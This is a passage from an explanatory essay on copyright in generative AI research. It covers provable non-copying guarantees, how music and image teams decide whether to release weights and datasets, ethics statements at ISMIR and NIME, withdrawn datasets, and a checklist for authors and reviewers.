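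An experiment by Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi supports the same conclusion. They repeatedly asked a protected image model for the same picture and kept the closest match. With the picture's original caption, their success rate rose from 0.40% for a single try to 13.64%. With optimized prompts, it rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. Cohen considers this strong evidence of a weakness but notes that they slightly changed the protection method, so the original guarantee may not apply to their version.

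Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that it is no legal defense that the defendant would have copied the work from somewhere else anyway. If both halves of the training set include a fan site that quotes a poem in full, the "safe" model can reproduce the poem, and the definition allows the builder's model to reproduce it too. To avoid this, the builder would have to find every quotation and adaptation, which is much harder than removing duplicate files.

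Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that mathematical limits of this kind can't replace copyright law. They are too strict when they restrict the use of facts, ideas or public-domain works, and too lenient when one work's expression appears in many others.

The definition also does not cover the weights. Vyas and colleagues say that their system may contain a full description of its training data, so the system could meet the definition and still be a copy under the Munich court's reasoning.

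### Protecting the careful user

Cohen's own definition starts from the model's user. He imagines a clean room, a workplace where engineers design a compatible product without seeing the original. A user is blameless if they would be very unlikely to copy a protected work using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. The training method is acceptable if a blameless user is also unlikely to copy with the real model. The definition covers any number of prompts and, under mild assumptions, excludes models like the one in Cohen's proof.

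Cohen proves that a builder can meet it with differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single example can change the finished model, usually by adding noise. This measure therefore affects the weights as well as the output. The training set must also be "golden", meaning that no protected work is the source of more than one item. It could include the cover of *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. In the simplest case,

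chance of copying ≤ (e^ε × N + 1) × β

where N is the number of protected works behind the training set, β is the user's chance of copying in the clean room, and ε measures how much one example can affect the model.

Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could keep β between one in a million and one in a billion. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the chance of copying is at most about 3% if β is one in a billion, but the bound exceeds 100%, and so is useless, if β is one in a million. Cohen calls the result mostly theoretical and thinks a golden dataset is feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for training a large model from scratch. The approach could suit a company that fine-tunes an existing model on a small catalog, although the guarantee would not cover what that model had already memorized.

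Nobody can check whether a user was blameless, so Cohen suggests a simpler rule under which the provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could examine the training set and count how often the work appears.

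## Publishing music and image models trained on unlicensed data

A research team that has trained a model on unlicensed data has to decide what to publish. The paper seldom contains protected works, but the model's weights may, and a dataset of songs or pictures does. Withholding the weights and dataset limits further copying but makes the results harder to check. Academic teams have made very different choices, and conference rules give them little guidance.

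### Withholding, sharing on request and publishing links

Google withheld MusicLM in 2023. Its developers had found few memorized passages, but they thought the risks, including the misappropriation of creative work, needed more study. They published MusicCaps, a set of music captions, which Modrzejewski and colleagues note became the default benchmark for text-to-music models. Other teams could compare their scores with MusicLM's, but they could not examine its weights or repeat the memorization test.

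Sarmento, Kumar and colleagues (2021) built *DadaGP*, a dataset of 26,181 songs in the format of GuitarPro, a program for writing guitar and band music. They converted the songs into tokens and put the token files in Zenodo, an online research archive, where researchers have to apply for access.

The protected music is still present after conversion to tokens. The tokens record the instrument, string, fret and timing of each note, and the team's own software turns them back into GuitarPro files. A transcription of a recent rock song copies the composition in either format. Requiring people to apply for access limits who receives these copies, but it does not replace the songwriters' permission.

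LAION published captions and links to pictures, but not the pictures themselves. *LAION-5B* (2022) states that LAION releases its metadata under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons license that allows almost any use with credit, and that LAION does not own the copyright in the images or text. The license therefore covers only LAION's own work in compiling the list.

Music researchers had used similar workarounds for years. *Prevailing Research Areas for Music AI in the Era of Foundation Models* (Wei, Modrzejewski and colleagues, 2024) describes three: sharing only a small amount of audio, features computed from the audio, or track IDs. Features such as tempo and loudness may be enough to train a program that recognizes genres, but a model that generates sound usually needs the recordings.

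### Papers that defend their data

Some teams argue that the law already permits what they did. Rahman, Paul and colleagues (2024) built *SONICS*, a dataset for training programs to recognize AI-generated songs. It provides YouTube links for 48,090 real songs and audio files for 49,074 songs made with Suno and Udio. The team argues that US fair use covers the dataset because it serves research, and points out that peer-reviewed conferences have accepted other datasets made with generative models.

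The release links to the original recordings instead of including them, but it may still contain some protected material. Suno generated 6,132 of the songs from the lyrics of real songs, so anyone who publishes those files also publishes the lyrics. The team chose a non-commercial Creative Commons license for the generated songs, but it cannot license lyrics that belong to someone else.

Rahman and colleagues also checked whether the generated songs copied real ones. They ranked pairs of songs by similarity, using a network designed for pictures, then inspected the 50 highest-scoring generated songs and found no exact matches. This is weak evidence against copying, because a familiar tune in a new performance is not an exact match and could rank well below the top 50.

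European teams rely on the EU's copyright exception for research. For *Moûsai*, Schneider, Kamal and colleagues (2023) trained a text-to-music model on 50,000 songs, taking the titles from seven large Spotify playlists and downloading the audio from YouTube. They say the EU rule allows infringing copies to be used in scientific research, which is too broad, because the exception requires lawful access. It may also not have covered all of their work, since they had computing access in Zürich as well as Germany, and Switzerland is outside the EU.

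A narrower use of the same exception is easier to defend. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) studied how people make AI music by examining songs that users had published on Suno and Udio. Both services' terms forbid collecting this data, but the EU exception overrides such terms for research organizations. The researchers, a publicly funded group, published a list of links but withheld the song metadata for legal reasons.

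In a 2019 comment to the US Patent and Trademark Office, which Sarmento and colleagues quote, OpenAI took the broadest position, that training AI systems was fair use under current law. US courts have since ruled for some developers and against others, so a paper that simply asserts fair use doesn't settle whether its training qualifies.

### Papers that warn their users

Other teams publish a model and warn users that its output may copy existing work. Thickstun, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipatory Music Transformer*, trained a model that composes accompaniments on Lakh MIDI, a large collection of files that store notes rather than sound. They write that users should assume any output risks infringing copyright. They based this warning on evidence that text and image models reproduce their training data, and did not test their own model for memorized songs.

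Thickstun and colleagues also presumed that the real restrictions on the Lakh MIDI dataset were tighter than its license suggested. The dataset carries a Creative Commons license that allows any use with credit, but its files come from many sources, and a large number are transcriptions of pop songs.

They nevertheless released the weights under the Apache License, which permits commercial use. This is consistent because they can license only their own rights, not those of a songwriter whose tune the model has memorized. A user who reads the license but not the paper's appendix could easily miss this limit.

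*Generating Symbolic Music from Natural Language Prompts using an LLM-Enhanced Dataset* (2024) warns that systems built on its dataset of musical scores may infringe copyright. *Equivariant Music Transformer* (2026) gives a similar warning about the Lakh MIDI dataset and urges anyone who deploys a model trained on it to obtain suitable licenses.

These warnings are honest, but they leave users to check for copying, which the researchers are better placed to do. A user who has never heard a song cannot recognize it in the output, and usually cannot easily search the training set. A warning is more useful with test results, including which songs the model reproduced, from what prompts and how often.

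### A study of ethics statements

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examines what researchers write about such risks. It reviews two conferences and a set of prominent papers from the previous five years. The conferences are ISMIR, the main one on music information retrieval (the computer analysis of music), and NIME, which covers new musical instruments and interfaces. The study includes only the NIME papers that mention AI or machine learning.

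| Sample | Papers | Papers with an ethics statement | Statements that discuss copyright infringement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISMIR 2024 | 133 | 37 | 13 |
| NIME 2024 and 2025 | 50 | 49 | No count given |
| Prominent papers on music generation | 25 | 13 | 2 |

The researchers judged 29 of the 37 ISMIR statements to be effective, meaning they discussed possible ethical consequences of the work. Thirteen of these (45%) mentioned copyright, more than mentioned any other harm. Six of the other eight statements said only that an ethics board had approved the project. The last two reported no potential problems or just described the history and ownership of the data.

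Only two of the 25 prominent papers discussed copyright infringement. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of acknowledging the risk, since 20 of the papers had at least one author from industry.

The contrast is smaller across all papers, with copyright appearing in 10% of the ISMIR sample and 8% of the prominent one. The result also depends on how the researchers sorted the statements. They put six other statements from the prominent papers under a separate heading, legal acquisition of data, although these also concern rights. MusicLM's statement mentions misappropriation and describes a test for memorized music, but the researchers listed it only under bias and cultural appropriation.

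The researchers hold up the ethics statement by Thickstun and colleagues as a model. It is 1,576 words long, compared with a median of 147 among the prominent papers, and it covers musicians' jobs and the dominance of Western music as well as copyright. They criticize statements that defend a project in advance instead of considering whom it might harm. They praise Schneider and colleagues for disclosing how they collected their songs, but object that their ethics statement only argues that the collection was legal. The VampNet paper, whose model was trained on hundreds of thousands of scraped songs, has no ethics statement.

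The study measures what authors write, which can differ from what they do. Thickstun and colleagues wrote the most thorough statement in the sample, but still published the weights of a model that they thought might produce plagiarized music. A songwriter would learn more from a list of training songs and a memorization test than from such a statement.

Barnett and colleagues want audio conferences to require a separate ethics page and to show authors good examples. They also suggest making the page due with the abstract, a week before the paper, so that authors don't write it as an afterthought.

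### What conferences ask for

ISMIR's 2024 rules allowed an optional extra page for ethics. NIME requires an ethics statement, but its instructions mention funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, not copyright. Barnett and colleagues found that many authors wrote a single paragraph that followed those instructions closely.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required a statement on broader impact in 2020 and later moved the subject to a checklist. In the 2025 checklist, the conference asked authors whether they had credited the owners of the datasets, code and models they used and respected the licenses. Under the conference's code of ethics, authors should not use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticize them.

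In recent years, CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, has expected authors who claim a new dataset as a contribution to make it public by the deadline for final versions. This helps other researchers but puts pressure on teams whose datasets contain works they are allowed to copy but not distribute.

A question about a dataset's license may not reveal whether the copyright owners of the works in it gave permission. A team that trained on Lakh MIDI could truthfully name the dataset's Creative Commons license and credit its creator, even though many of the songs belong to other people. Conferences revise their rules every year, so authors should check the call for papers for the year they submit.

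### Datasets and models that disappeared

Rights holders have forced some widely used datasets offline. WebVid-10M, which researchers used to train and test many early video models, contained only captions and links to preview clips on the website of Shutterstock, a stock media company. Its creators at Oxford still withdrew it in February 2024 after Shutterstock demanded that they stop distributing it. The archive that hosted Books3 removed it in August 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group.

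LAION took LAION-5B offline after researchers found that it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. It later published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that the cleaning removed 2,236 identified links. The cleaning was a safety measure and did not settle any copyright complaint.

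It is sometimes unclear why a model or dataset is no longer available. Modrzejewski and colleagues found that the developers of the song generator LeVo had withdrawn its code and weights by July 2026, but give no reason. Sarmento and colleagues list Wikifonia, once one of the largest collections of song melodies and chords, as no longer available.

Withdrawing a dataset does not delete existing copies, so it divides laboratories that downloaded the data in time from those that did not. A newcomer who wants to repeat an experiment on WebVid-10M must find an old copy or use different clips.

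### What science loses when data stays private

A dataset of links can change even while it remains online. By the time a paper on Suno and Udio was submitted, 4.59% of its Udio links and 1.02% of its Suno links had stopped working. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) concludes that dead links make it impossible to reproduce LAION-5B in full. Dead links also create a security risk, because anyone who buys an expired domain can put different pictures at its addresses.

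Missing files can bias a result as well as shrink a dataset. If 5% of the YouTube links in SONICS stopped working, a new user would have about 45,700 real songs but still all 49,074 generated ones. The missing songs would probably not be random, since record companies remove some kinds of upload more often than others.

A team can reduce these problems by publishing a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents. Others can then check whether they have downloaded the same file. For audio that a website may compress again, an acoustic fingerprint works better because it identifies the recording even when the file has changed. Neither method can recover a missing file.

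Incomplete descriptions of training data cause similar trouble. Schneider and colleagues report 50,000 songs, but the genre counts in their paper add up to only about 20,000. They published their collection code, which helps, but the playlists and YouTube search results it relies on can change. Without a list of the songs, a reader cannot tell which ones the model learned from.

Withholding a model's weights also prevents other researchers from building on it. MusicGen's developers published its weights, and the model became the most common open baseline in the papers that Modrzejewski and colleagues reviewed. Researchers have built tools on it for editing music, adding instruments and controlling chords. Wei and colleagues describe how researchers used OpenAI's Jukebox, an earlier song generator, for tasks other than generating songs, such as separating a mix into its instruments. They note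 that companies such as Suno offer researchers no model to build on.

Models are hard to compare when their training data is secret. If a university's model scores lower than a commercial one, the company may have a better design, or it may have used 100 times as much music. It may also have trained on the test songs, in which case the score partly measures memorization. For the same reason, the comparison tables that Modrzejewski and colleagues compiled cannot show which innovations improved music models.

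Controlled experiments can answer such questions. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite a study by Tal and colleagues that compared two ways of generating music using the same data and architecture. It found that each had advantages but neither was better overall. Academic competitions can also control for data by giving every team the same Creative Commons training set. Muse, an open song generator, was released along with its licensed, synthetic training music.

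### Do academic datasets launder data for companies?

In 2022 the writer and programmer Andy Baio accused technology companies of "data laundering". In his account, a university or non-profit collects copyrighted works for research, which the law and the public tolerate more readily than commercial use. A company then uses the resulting dataset or model commercially without having collected the works itself.

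Baio had real examples. Stability AI supported LAION's work and supplied the computing power for Stable Diffusion, which university researchers helped develop. It then sold access to the model. Meta trained a video generator on WebVid-10M. Music research has similar ties to companies. Schneider and colleagues relied on a research exception for the songs they used, and they thank Stability AI for computing resources. Such support gives a company a reason to want the results, but it does not prove that the company directed the research.

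EU law guards against one form of this by banning preferential access for a company that controls a research organization. But if the organization publishes a model for everyone, the company can use it without needing preferential access.

Researchers can reply that public datasets are the main reason anyone outside the companies knows what models copy. The best-known extraction test on Stable Diffusion and the search tool for artists both relied on LAION's public list. Companies would still collect the material without public datasets, but outsiders would know less about it.

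A legal reply is also available, and it works better for datasets than for weights. The research exception that protected LAION in the Hamburg courts does not cover a company that downloads the pictures to train a commercial model. But a company can use weights without handling the training files. If the weights contain no protected works, a German rights holder may have nothing to sue the company over, even though the model depends on a research exception the company could not have used itself.

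The charge is therefore strongest when a team trains under a research exception and then releases the weights for commercial use. A non-commercial license, like the one on MusicGen's weights, reduces the problem, but the team would still have to find and pursue anyone who ignored the license. Few universities have the money for that.

### What authors and reviewers can check

Reviewers cannot settle whether training was fair use, a question on which judges disagree. They can make sure that a paper contains the facts a lawyer or another researcher would need. Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend stating the sources, hours and licenses of the training data and reporting a memorization test. Authors and reviewers can go through these questions together:

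1. **Where did the works come from?** A dataset's name is not enough. For music, the authors should say whether its license covers the compositions, the recordings or only the list of files.
2. **Which acts does the legal defense cover?** An exception that permits copying for analysis may not permit publishing the files or distributing the weights.
3. **What has the team tested?** The paper should describe the prompts, the detector and the controls, and should say so if nobody tested for memorization.
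4. **Does the main claim need the unlicensed data?** A new training method can often be compared with an old one on openly licensed works.
5. **What will still be available in five years?** Links, weights and accounts on commercial services can all disappear, so the authors should keep a dated record of what they used.

Authors should answer the fourth question before they collect any data. By the time reviewers see the paper, the copying has already happened, and repeating the training may cost more than the team can afford.

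### Choosing what to release

A team can combine the options below, but none of them makes the original training lawful.

| What the team releases | Rights that the release touches | What others can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | None in the training works, unless the paper prints lyrics, scores or pictures | The method, if the description is complete, but not the results |
| Code | Rights in the code itself | The method on other data |
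| Weights on request | Rights in any works the weights contain, each time the team sends a copy | Outputs and memorization tests, by approved researchers |
| Open weights | The same rights, with a new copy at every download | Outputs, memorization tests and further training, by anyone |
| Dataset links | Rights in any captions or lyrics included, while users need their own legal basis for the files | Roughly the same training set, as long as the links work |
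| Dataset files | The rights to copy and distribute every work, which for a song means both the composition and the recording | The training run, given the code and enough computing power |

A German university might train a song generator on 20,000 commercial songs bought as downloads, relying on the research exception for the copies it makes. To test the model, the researchers might choose 500 of the songs at random, prompt the model with their lyrics and search the outputs for known tunes. If they confirmed that the model reproduces the melodies of six, and the same rate held for the other songs, it could reproduce about 240 in total.

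The team can publish the paper, the code and a list of the songs with their ISRCs, the international codes that identify recordings. Another laboratory could use the list to buy the same collection for about €20,000, at one euro per song. The research exception does not allow the team to distribute the audio files to the public.

Publishing the weights openly would be risky. Under the Munich court's reasoning, which is still open to appeal, everyone in Germany who downloaded the model would also copy the songs it had memorized. Sending the weights on request would mean fewer copies but raise the same issue. German law lets non-commercial researchers share their copies with a limited circle of research partners and with individuals who check the quality of the research. No court has decided whether this covers a model's weights, so the team would need legal advice before relying on it.

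A safer choice is to keep the first model on the university's computers and let reviewers send it prompts. The team can use the same code to train a second model on openly licensed music, test it, and publish its weights. If the paper claims that a new design beats an old one, the team should train both designs on the open music so that anyone can check the comparison. Readers would then have to take the team's word only for how well the design works on commercial songs.
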